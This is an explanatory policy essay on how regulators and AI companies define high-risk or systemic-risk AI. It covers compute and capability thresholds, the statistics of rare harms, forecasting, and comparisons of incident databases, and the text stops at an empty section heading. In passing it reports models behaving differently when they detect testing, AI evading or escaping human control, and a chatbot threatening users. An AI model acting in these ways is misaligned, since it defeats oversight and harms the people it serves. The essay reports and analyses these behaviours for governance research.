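The "high-impact capabilities" by which the EU AI Act identifies models posing systemic risk are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Under Article 51 the Commission can also designate a model that it judges to have equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. Annex XIII lists what it should consider:

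- the number of parameters, or weights
- the quality or size of the training data
- the amount of computation used in training
- the kinds of input and output, such as text or images
- results on benchmarks and other evaluations of ability
- reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end users

The EU standard compares a model with other models, whereas the companies' thresholds describe specific things a model can do. A model can enter the EU class because it is among the best in the world, before anyone has shown how it would hurt people. Regulators therefore don't have to predict every threat model, but the class may include leading models that turn out to be harmless. Providers of models in the class must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against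 theft or attack.

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025, names four risks that signatories must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also search for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, using information that includes serious incidents and near misses. Signing is voluntary, but following the Code is one way for companies to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI signed, so it must assess manipulation under the Code even though it dropped persuasion from its own framework. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework to explain how its practices fit the Code and SB 53.

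California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

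These definitions can classify the same event differently. An AI-assisted chemical attack that killed 100 people would be a catastrophe under California's SB 53 but would fall well short of OpenAI's standard for severe harm. Anthropic reserves "catastrophic" for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, and addresses the statutory term in separate documents. SB 53 also requires the harm to come from a "single incident", so it would not cover 60 deaths that a chatbot contributed to one at a time over a year.

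### Computation as a stand-in for ability

Testing a model's capabilities is slow and the results can be disputed, so lawmakers also count the arithmetic operations used in training, as in the EU's presumption at 10<sup>25</sup>. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes such counts as a proxy for capability and notes that a US executive order, which President Trump has since revoked, required reports from developers whose training exceeded 10<sup>26</sup> operations. SB 53 uses 10<sup>26</sup> to define a frontier model. Developers can estimate the count before training starts, and nobody needs to agree on a threat model first.

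*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives a strong reason to doubt the higher figure. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. California's lawmakers count later stages of training as well as the first. Kaplan's figure also includes those stages, according to a clarification on social media reported in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. A commenter on the post pointed out that the largest Claude models may still have used more, since Kaplan wrote only "most".

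SB 53's definition of a frontier model therefore leaves out some of the most capable models of the year. The EU's lower figure covers more models. A model trained with 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations would fall just outside California's definition but have nine times the EU's figure. More efficient training will shrink that margin too. If developers learn each year to get the same ability from a third of the computation, a model that needs 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations now will need 10<sup>25</sup>, the EU's figure, in two years.

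A fixed threshold can also be over-inclusive, since it catches models that took a great deal of computation to train but have since fallen behind. EU legislators allowed for both errors. A provider whose model exceeds the threshold must notify the Commission but may argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. Computation is therefore a first filter, followed by judgements of capability. SB 53 has no equivalent way to cover a capable model that falls below its threshold.

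Another candidate is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each limit only once their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a set milestone. Loss has the advantage over computation of measuring a result of training rather than an input to it. But Kaplan notes that loss does not depend on the later stage of reinforcement learning, in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in what they can do.

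### Limits on ability and limits on risk

A risk threshold specifies what probability and size of harm are acceptable, which a capability threshold leaves open. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then relying mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions, because a model's abilities are easier to evaluate than its risk.

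A simple calculation shows how one could lead to the other. Let *N* be the number of attempted attacks a year, *p*<sub>0</sub> the chance that an attempt succeeds without AI, and *p*<sub>1</sub> the chance with it. If society will accept an added risk of at most *T* a year, then for rare events the rule is roughly

*N* × (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>0</sub>) ≤ *T*

Suppose ten people attempt an attack each year, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, and society will accept an added risk of 1 in 10,000 a year. An AI model could then raise each attacker's chance to 2 in 100,000 without exceeding that limit. The capability threshold would be the point at which the model doubles a novice's chance of success, an effect researchers could look for in a trial.

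But if 100 people try each year, the same limit allows a rise of only 10%, which a trial with a few dozen novices could not reliably detect. Nobody knows the true number of would-be attackers, and a guess that is ten times too low makes the tolerable rise look ten times too large. This uncertainty is a practical reason to use capability thresholds in daily decisions. Working out a risk threshold is still useful because it makes the guess visible. A company that writes only "significantly help" has also made some assumption about attackers and acceptable deaths, but outsiders cannot see it.

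SB 53 specifies the size of the harm but describes its probability only as "foreseeable and material", and it lets companies set the capability thresholds. Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators, rather than companies, should ultimately decide how much risk is too much.

### Why draw the line before anyone is hurt

The best argument for forward-looking categories is that good safeguards take time to build and some harms cannot be undone. If a company needs a year to protect its model weights against skilled thieves, it has to start a year before it has a model they badly want. Waiting for the first theft would be useless, because the thieves could remove the safeguards from their copy and nobody could take it back. A pandemic is also irreversible, and with harms like these the first recorded incident may be the disaster that the rule was supposed to prevent.

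People who disagree about the future of AI can also agree on thresholds. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, observes that commitments of the form "if a model can do this, we will do that" are compatible with a range of beliefs about AI progress. Someone who thinks that models will never help to make a weapon can easily accept the rule, because they expect it never to apply. A rule based on past incidents doesn't make agreement this easy, because people have to agree that a harm is serious after they have become attached to the product that caused it.

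Thresholds also give safety staff grounds to demand a company's attention. Anthropic counts this among the past successes of its policy, and now sets public goals meant to have the same effect. Companies can also slow down without a threshold. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November 2026 so that safety and security measures could keep up. Its policy expressly allows pauses that its formal commitments don't require. Published thresholds and voluntary pauses can both give safety measures time to catch up, but outsiders can plan only around the thresholds.

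### Vague thresholds

Many thresholds depend on words such as "significantly", "substantially" and "severe". Two honest testers could disagree about whether the same results put a model over the threshold, and a company under commercial pressure has a motive to choose the lenient reading.

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how hard it is to define a capability threshold precisely. The company added a threshold of this kind in October 2024, split it in two in March 2025, and rewrote it in 2026. A model now reaches it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automated research. Anthropic had to explain that doubling means two years of normal progress in one. If computation and efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, effective scale grows ninefold,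 so doubled progress means 81-fold growth (9 × 9), not 18-fold. In July 2026 the company revised the definition again to cover a case in which AI speeds up research while other factors slow it down. It acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Measuring whether a model has crossed this threshold has been no easier than defining it. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the earlier version, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Later that year METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up research at the company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic removed most of the evidence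 METR had found most informative to avoid helping competitors, so readers cannot assess it.

Defenders of flexible wording reply that precise rules go out of date. Anthropic once required a sixfold safety margin between a model's current scale and the next threshold, then dropped the figure because nobody could predict abilities that precisely. It also stopped relying on tests specified in advance, since these might miss new dangers or flag a model too early. Developers must now argue that a model is far enough from the threshold. The defenders' reply is fair while the science is young, but this approach makes the decision depend more on whoever judges the argument.

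### Companies that draw their own lines

At present, companies usually judge the risk of their own models. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer normally make the final decision about whether a risk assessment is adequate. Companies can also change their own thresholds. OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model that posed more than a "medium" risk (Fortune, 2025), but its 2025 framework allows it to release a model at the High level once the safeguards are adequate. Google may accept weaker safeguards for a model if competitors already offer similar abilities with few protections, because its own release would then add little risk. This reasoning is sound for any single release, but if every company follows it, the least careful company sets the standard for the rest.

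A company can have good reasons to relax a capability threshold. Anthropic's first policy treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help as a reason for stronger safeguards. In October 2024, the company reduced this to a checkpoint that prompts more testing. It explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and that the abilities it first described did not justify the stricter standard. If that judgement was right, the company removed an unnecessary requirement before bearing its full burden, and probably sooner than a legislature would have.

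Companies also had the models, the test results and many of the specialists before governments did, which is a reason for them to write the first drafts. Lawmakers have since begun to limit companies' discretion. Under SB 53, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that includes their own thresholds, and can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if they don't follow it. In Europe, the Code names four risks, which makes it harder for a signatory to leave out an inconvenient category. A company can still set a threshold too high under either measure.

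### Doubtful tests

Capability thresholds depend on reliable tests, and Open Philanthropy warns that capability evaluations are not on track to play the role policymakers expect of them. Testers can underestimate a model if they fail to elicit its best performance. Anthropic found in 2024 that some of its evaluations had omitted basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, although it thought a serious underestimate unlikely. Models may also detect that they are being tested and behave differently.

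Developers can compensate by treating doubt as a reason for caution and putting the burden of proof on whoever says a model is safe. Google's alert thresholds serve a similar purpose. These safety margins work when testers are slightly wrong about a known ability, but they offer little protection against dangers from an ability that nobody tested.

### Harms that depend on the user

Some harms have little to do with how capable a model is. A chatbot that encourages a lonely person's delusions may need no more skill than one that helps someone else through a bad week. The harm depends on who is using the chatbot, for how long and in what state of mind. A capability test would give both chatbots the same score, and there may be no level of capability at which such harm begins.

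*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model* makes the related criticism that capability thresholds and computation limits govern what developers must do but do little to determine who may access a capability. It proposes using the same evaluations to set different tiers of access. This approach suits dangerous expertise, which a company can reserve for vetted laboratories, but it suits companionship less well because the people most at risk may be ordinary adults with standard accounts.

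The companies reply that their frameworks were never supposed to cover everything. Anthropic handles other harms through its usage policy and research on social effects, and Google has separate responsibility practices. Limiting a framework to a few extreme dangers probably makes it easier to follow, but its thresholds then cannot serve as a general definition of high-risk AI, however well developers test for them. Annex XIII comes closer because its criteria include the number of users, but not how vulnerable they are.

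## What does it show that a feared harm has not happened yet?

Most capability thresholds are meant to prevent disasters that have not happened, such as a pandemic started with a model's help. Fairly simple statistics show how much the absence of these disasters so far rules out. Some critics take this record to suggest that the thresholds guard against fiction, and some defenders answer that a few years without a disaster prove nothing, but neither view is quite right.

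### What a clean record rules out

Suppose surgeons perform a new operation 300 times and no patient dies. The operation may be perfectly safe, or the surgeons may have been lucky. If the true death rate were 1%, the chance that all 300 patients survived would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. A higher death rate would make that even less likely. Statisticians therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the death rate is at most about 1%.

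By the rule of three, if an event has not occurred in *n* independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 3/*n*. The 3 comes from solving (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05 for the rate *p*. When *p* is small, the solution is close to ln(20)/*n*, and ln(20) is almost exactly 3. The approximation is good for more than about 30 trials.

For events that happen at random over time, we can count years instead of trials. ChatGPT, the chatbot that brought general-purpose AI to a mass public, came out in November 2022. Four years without a catastrophe are compatible with a rate of up to 3/4, or 0.75, catastrophes a year. At that rate, there would be a 53% chance of at least one catastrophe in any given year. The record so far therefore rules out only forecasts of about one catastrophe a year or more.

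A rate of zero fits the record best, so the upper bound is not an estimate of the rate. But the bound falls slowly. It would take 300 years without the harm to bring it down to 1% a year, and 30,000 years to reach 1 in 10,000.

The risk next year is the rate of catastrophes per use multiplied by the number of uses. People have used chatbots billions of times without a catastrophe, so the bound per use is tiny, but if people use AI as much next year as in the past four years combined, the bound for that year is still three catastrophes. Counting uses is more helpful for common harms. If doctors check a million notes written by a transcription program and find no dangerous error, the error rate is probably below 3 in a million. The doctors have to check because the rule assumes that somebody would have noticed the event if it had happened.

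The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a formula that gives a single estimate instead of a bound. After *n* trials without an event, the estimated chance of one in the next trial is 1/(*n* + 2), so after four years without a disaster, the chance of one in the fifth is 1 in 6. Because the formula uses only the number of trials, it gives the same estimate for every disaster that has not happened in four years, however absurd. People need to know how a disaster would come about to judge whether it is plausible.

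### One disaster can outweigh the whole record

A technology might cause 100 ordinary accidents a year, each costing €1 million, and also carry a 1% chance each year of a disaster costing €100 billion. The accidents would cost €100 million a year, and the disaster would cost €1 billion a year on average, ten times as much. There is a 96% chance that four years would pass without a disaster. An analyst who averaged the losses recorded over those years would estimate €100 million a year, one eleventh of the true average of €1.1 billion.

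Losses of this sort are heavy-tailed, meaning very large ones are rare but not rare enough to ignore. In a common model, the chance of a loss greater than *x* is proportional to *x*<sup>−α</sup>. If α is 1, losses ten times as large are ten times as rare, so each tenfold range of sizes contributes equally to the average. If α is one half, losses ten times as large are only about three times as rare, and the average depends mostly on the largest possible loss. Short records tend to understate such averages because most do not include the worst event.

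This is a serious weakness in categories drawn only from incidents, but it doesn't justify every category based on anticipated harm. The 1% in the example was an assumption. An advocate with no evidence can get the same €1 billion a year by imagining a disaster a thousand times larger with a probability of 1 in 100,000. The arithmetic shows why the probability of rare disasters should matter to officials, but they can't use it to estimate that probability.

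### Older models are a poor guide to newer ones

The rule of three also assumes that the rate stays the same. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which had nine successful launches before the tenth killed its crew in 1986, and says that those successes contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings. Even at a constant rate, nine successes were too few to be reassuring, since they were compatible with a failure rate of up to 28%. But the cold at the tenth launch stiffened the rubber seals in a booster rocket, and the earlier launches, which took place in warmer weather, had not really tested those conditions.

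New AI models change the conditions in a similar way. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices to develop biological or chemical weapons. The years in which people used weaker models provide little evidence about that danger. If a model with a worrying ability has been available for three months, the relevant record is only a quarter of a year long, so the upper bound is 12 catastrophes a year, which is too high to be reassuring.

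The same review judged that the systems of early 2026 lacked the abilities needed to escape human control permanently. If so, optimists and pessimists would both have predicted that none would escape, and the fact that none had is no reason to prefer either side. A clean record counts against a warning only if the warning implied that something should have happened by now. A 2022 prediction that chatbots would lead to a biological attack within three years was wrong, but the absence of an attack so far neither refutes nor supports a prediction that one will happen eventually.

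### The case for acting before harm

Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem the "evidence dilemma". AI abilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers who act early may entrench ineffective or harmful rules, and those who wait may leave people unprotected. They take no position on what governments should do, but they observe that the evidence is uneven. It is good for harms from AI-generated media, but depends on modelling, laboratory studies and theory for dangers that future abilities might bring.

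Casper and colleagues argue that requiring too much evidence before regulating AI can prevent people from gathering that evidence. They were responding to calls for "evidence-based" AI policy. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on advanced AI, he said he wanted regulation based on empirical evidence. The bill's critics in Congress had complained that there was little evidence of mass casualties from advanced models.

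Part of their argument is that companies have an incentive not to document harms. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users. The company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong, and it was not required to. Lawyers commonly advise engineers not to put dangers in writing, because opposing lawyers may later use the documents in court. If companies control most of the evidence and can be sued over it, they are partly responsible for a shortage of it.

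The paper also compares today's demands for more evidence with those of the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries. This comparison is less convincing as a case for acting before harm, because the tobacco industry was disputing a harm that had already been recorded. Smokers had been dying of lung cancer for decades by 1965, when a cancer doctor urged the US Congress not to act without a thorough understanding. The ozone layer is a better precedent. The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, quoted by Casper and colleagues, explain that scientists predicted the damage before anyone detected it, and that the prediction led people to look for it. However, both examples come from a list of warnings that turned out to be right.

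A more useful part of the paper separates two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers can do with their systems, as a ban does. Process rules govern how developers work, for example by requiring them to register a model, assess its risks or report incidents. Limited understanding can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt a process rule, which is less burdensome and helps to improve that understanding. Casper and colleagues list 15 process measures. By their count, in February 2025 the EU had nine of them in full and five in part, while the United States had only one in full, a government AI institute.

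The evidence needed to call a type of AI high-risk depends on the duties that follow. Many of the EU AI Act's high-risk duties, such as documentation and automatic logging, are process rules, and a plausible threat might be enough to justify them. But a product that fails the conformity assessment cannot be sold, so that requirement may need stronger evidence. Because one label brings both kinds of duty, officials may find it hard to decide whether to apply it when the evidence is strong enough for one but too weak for the other.

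### The case against precaution

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out an opposing view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published in April 2025 by the Knight Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University. They expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new tools slowly and test them in minor roles before trusting them with important ones. They object to restricting people on the basis of probability estimates that nobody can justify, though they do not deny that AI is dangerous.

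People can base a probability on past cases, as car insurers do, or on an exact model, as poker players do. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that neither exists for AI catastrophes, and that forecasters' personal estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. They add that the state in a liberal democracy should not limit freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

Narayanan and Kapoor define "speculative" risk more narrowly than people usually do. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. That risk was speculative because the true chance was either 0% or 100%, and better measurements could reveal which. The risk of nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because it depends on events that no measurement could settle in advance. A harm can therefore be absent from the recent record without being speculative.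 Narayanan and Kapoor apply the word mainly to catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend, with disastrous results.

Without grounded probabilities, however, nobody can show whether the risk is 10% or one in a million, and officials still have to choose. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a May 2026 Knight Institute essay by the same two authors, acknowledges that slow adoption offers little protection against misuse. Attackers do not have to wait for institutions such as hospitals to redesign their procedures.

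That essay argues that an intervention needs stronger justification the more of three features it has: it anticipates harm, it burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and it bypasses normal lawmaking. A capability threshold in law would have the first two, because it restricts developers to prevent harm that others might cause. The essay cites as a warning the US government's attempts to restrict encryption software, which included export controls and a criminal investigation of a programmer. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

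Kapoor and Narayanan prefer resilience, meaning the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. To guard against biological attacks, governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, which would help whether or not the attacker used AI. Because these measures are also taken before harm occurs, Kapoor and Narayanan disagree with Casper and colleagues less than it seems. Both sides support transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, but they disagree about whether governments should ever stop a company from releasing a model. Resilience is attractive when defences can be ready in time, but Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the US government has been bad at building them.

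In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects more generally to the precautionary principle, the idea that regulators should act against possible harms without waiting for proof. He argues that a strong version of the principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. For example, a government that blocks a biology model because it might help make a weapon may delay a vaccine the model would have helped design. That delay is also a possible harm, so the principle forbids blocking the model as well as releasing it. People overlook this contradiction because they notice some risks and ignore others.

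Sunstein's objection is decisive against the strong version of the precautionary principle but does not apply to weaker ones. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a UN environment conference in 1992, says only that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Officials can still weigh the costs of acting against the costs of waiting. Sunstein also accepts special precautions against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, provided that regulators consider the costs of those precautions.

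### Rules that produce evidence

Rishi Bommasani and 19 colleagues, including Narayanan, took a position between these in *Science* in 2025, arguing that policy should generate the evidence it needs. An earlier article by many of the same people had said that highly committal policies should meet a high standard of evidence. Casper and colleagues criticised the earlier article's proposed next steps, such as a taxonomy of risks, as too vague to act on. They also objected that five of its 17 authors had not disclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect.

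*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) takes a similar middle position, counting modelling, simulation, adversarial testing and historical experience as evidence alongside observed harm. On this view, a legislature can act before a disaster happens, but only on evidence that an outsider could check.

A government might first require developers to test for a dangerous ability and report the results, then impose more burdensome safeguards only if the results are alarming. Similarly, when YR4 had a 2% chance of impact, the astronomers kept measuring until they could rule an impact out, without evacuating anyone. This approach works less well when the harm could occur before the measurements are complete, or when only the disaster itself would provide conclusive evidence.

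### Forecasts of ability

If a category depends on anticipated harm, the accuracy of the forecasts matters. The evidence on accuracy is much better for forecasts of what AI will be able to do than for forecasts of the harm it will cause, and success at one does not guarantee success at the other.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have exceptional records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected in six months tended to take between six and 18.

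Some forecasts badly underestimated AI progress. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. Todd reports that by October 2026 it had solved hundreds of important open problems.

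*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an earlier experiment, run by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt from 2021 to 2023, in which experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress on AI tests. The experts improved by the second year, but the superforecasters did not. Forecasters do not always underestimate progress, though. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The only large error was on a hacking test, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low, and this is the error that matters most to anyone setting thresholds.

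These results weaken the objection that forward-looking categories rest on exaggerated ideas of what AI will soon do. A lawmaker who had relied on superforecasters' timelines would have started too late.

### Forecasts of harm

An AI capability causes harm only if someone misuses it or it fails somewhere important, and if the defences do not hold. Employment is the clearest example of the gap between capability and harm. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on jobs or economic output by now, but AI became far more capable than they predicted. Bengio and colleagues found no effect on overall employment, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing. If a forecaster expected few job losses because AI would stay weak, the forecast was right but the reasoning was wrong, so the same reasoning should not be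 trusted for the next forecast.

Scored forecasts of catastrophic harm are much scarcer. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament of 172 questions in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts estimated risks from AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 questions that had known answers by mid-2025. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* explains that those 38 covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and AI tests. Equal accuracy over such a mixture is weak evidence of which group is better at predicting a catastrophe.

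Waiting for more results won't help much to settle how likely a catastrophe is. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk at 1% a year and another puts it at 5%. The first forecast implies a 96% chance of four years without a catastrophe and the second implies an 81% chance, so four such years favour the first only slightly. It would take about 73 years without a catastrophe to favour the first by 20 to 1, and by then the technology would have changed so much that neither forecast would apply to it.

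A better way to test forecasts of a harm is to score predictions about the steps that lead to it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends forecasting tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away. For biological weapons, forecasters could predict how much a new model will help novices in a laboratory trial, or how many suspicious orders DNA suppliers will receive. They could then learn from their errors without waiting for a deadly attack.

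### When a feared harm is a fair basis

A category based on a feared harm is fair to the companies it burdens if the people who define it give those companies something definite to dispute, starting with how the harm would happen. One such mechanism is that a model could supply the laboratory skills a novice lacks. Virologists can examine that particular step, and critics may be able to show that it is already easy, or impossible for other reasons. Officials can also use a stated mechanism to compare a rule for AI developers with a cheaper barrier elsewhere, such as screening DNA orders.

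Those who define a category by anticipated capabilities should also name a test result that would count against it. If novices with a model's help do no better than novices without it, the model has not reached the threshold. If this remains true for several generations of stronger models, lack of expertise was probably not the obstacle, and the category needs a new justification or should be dropped. Such a test is harder to find for deceptive AI. Someone who takes every bad result as proof of danger and every good result as proof of concealment has no test. But researchers can train a model to deceive and see whether their detection methods catch it, which at least tests whether a good result from those methods is informative.

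Finally, the duties should have an early review date, probably in a year or two, because AI abilities have far outrun forecasts. Reviewers would learn almost nothing from asking whether the disaster has happened, as the rule of three shows. They should ask whether the intermediate predictions came true and whether compliance cost as much as expected. Light duties could lapse unless renewed. Safeguards against an irreversible harm should probably stay in place until someone makes the case for removing them, as Anthropic did when it demoted its threshold for models that copy themselves.

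The European Commission excluded hypothetical risks from its first review of the high-risk list. It could instead have kept those that came with a mechanism and a test, and asked whoever proposed the others to supply both.

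## Do the AI risks that experts predict match the harms that are recorded?

Researchers have scored few forecasts of AI harm, but they can also compare experts' warnings with recorded incidents. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct comparison of this kind. It finds the same broad types of harm in both, but in different proportions. Fraud and other malicious uses make up a larger share of incidents than of warnings. Social and environmental harms make up 18% of researchers' warnings but 4% of incidents.

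### Three lists, seven categories

Rao and colleagues took developers' warnings from model cards, the documents that describe models on the Hugging Face site. In July 2024 they collected 461,181 cards. Only 64,116 had a section on risks, and about 85% of those sections contained nothing of substance, usually because the developer had not filled in the standard template. The other 9,668 cards, about 2% of the total, contained 37,401 mentions of risks.

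The study took researchers' warnings from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a collection of 967 risks from 43 earlier academic and industry frameworks. Its data on actual harms came from the 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database as of January 2025.

Rao and colleagues then sorted all three lists into the repository's seven categories. People had already labelled the researchers' risks by hand, and they used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, for the other two lists. GPT-4o picked out the risks in each model card, rewrote each as a short phrase, and assigned each of these risks and each incident to a category. Because the model's answers varied, they ran each classification three times and kept a category only if it came up at least twice. The method matched human labels for 83% of the researchers' risks and 84% of a sample of 50 developers' risks.

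| Category | Recorded incidents | Researchers' risks | Developers' risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 27% | About 40%, together with system failures | 44% |
| System failures and limitations | 24% | Included above | 37% |
| Malicious use | 22% | 17% | 4% |
| Misinformation | 13% | 6% | 10% |
| Privacy and security | 8% | 12% | 3% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 4% | 18% | Under 2% |
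| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 2% | 7% | 0.6% |

Developers wrote mostly about bias and technical faults, which account for about half of the incidents. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation make up 15% of incidents.

Researchers warn about malicious use and misinformation less than the recorded incidents would suggest, which Rao and colleagues call a blind spot. Warnings about socioeconomic harm and overreliance exceed the incidents, but here Rao and colleagues describe the researchers as forward-looking, because slow harms take longer to appear and seldom make the news. Both interpretations may be right, but if both are accepted, almost no result would count as a false alarm.

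### What the shares can show

A category's share of mentions depends on how finely people divide the subject as well as on how much it worries them, so it does not measure how likely those harms are. If a researcher lists job loss, inequality, pollution and fraud as four separate risks, three quarters of the list is socioeconomic or environmental, but the researcher has not claimed that these harms are three times as likely as fraud.

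Developers also copy each other's risk sections. About 96% of those on Hugging Face were exact duplicates, so a single warning could be counted many times. Rao and colleagues kept the duplicates in this comparison because the other two sources also contain repeats. This seems to have made little difference to the largest categories, since they report the same shares, 44% and 37%, for their catalogue of 2,863 unique risks.

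A different problem with shares of incidents is that they must add up to 100%, so more incidents of one kind lower the shares of the others. Overreliance on AI accounted for 2% of the 869 incidents, or about 17. If scammers had caused another 869 incidents and nothing else had changed, that share would have fallen to 1%, although overreliance would have harmed just as many people.

Sorting errors could also explain part of the smaller gaps. GPT-4o put 32 of the researchers' risks, about 3% of that list, under malicious use when people had placed them elsewhere. If it did the same with the incidents, sorting would account for about three of the five percentage points between researchers' warnings and incidents. GPT-4o may also have missed some malicious incidents, which would offset this. Rao and colleagues reply that many of these disagreements were not errors because the categories overlap.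 That is fair, but overlap still makes the shares less certain. The gap for developers, 4% against 22%, is much too large for sorting errors to explain.

A more basic limitation is that neither list of warnings contains dated forecasts. The model cards are a snapshot from July 2024, and many of the incidents are older, so some developers were describing harms that had already happened. Many warnings were also vague. One developer warned that a text-to-video model "outputs realistic faces". Scammers have used fake videos to take thousands of dollars from immigrants in Canada, but the developer did not say who might cause harm or who might suffer it, and Rao and colleagues consider the warning too broad to help anyone prevent harm.

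That example also suggests why developers write so little about fraud. A developer filling in a section on limitations naturally looks for the model's shortcomings, such as poor results in some languages, and may overlook fraud because scammers need a model that works well.

### A harm missing from the literature

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, examined 499 cases involving AI that generates text, images, audio or video, drawn from the AI Incident Database and a similar collection, AIAAIC. Two of them coded the cases by hand, mostly independently, and settled disagreements by discussion. They assigned each case up to two harms and as many contributing failures as applied. If a report left it unclear whether harm had occurred, they assumed it had. For example, when a chatbot persuaded its user to have a dog put down, they coded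 the case as though the decision had been wrong.

Malicious use contributed to 198 of the 499 incidents (40%). The most common harms were impersonation or identity theft (108 cases) and political manipulation (95). Most incidents hurt people who were not using the system, such as those whose faces appeared in fake videos. Li and colleagues contrast these findings with an earlier analysis of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI, in which most harms were not malicious and most victims were users of the systems. They attribute the difference to generative AI.

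Li and colleagues found 41 kinds of harm, and only one was missing from the earlier literature they had reviewed. They call it "overburdening ecosystems", meaning that AI-generated material overwhelms a place intended for human work. For example, several magazines closed their online submission forms after receiving large numbers of poor AI-written entries. Li and colleagues identified this harm in 26 incidents, compared with 11 for cyberattacks and 5 for loss of life.

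On this count, experts had already named 40 of the 41 harms. This is better evidence about blind spots than any of Rao and colleagues' shares, because it includes harms that experts mentioned only briefly. But the count probably overstates how many harms experts foresaw. The coders began with published lists of harms, so they would tend to fit new cases into existing entries. The people who wrote one of those lists had also tested it on reported incidents, so some of the 40 harms may have entered the literature only after somebody was hurt.

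### How the mix has shifted

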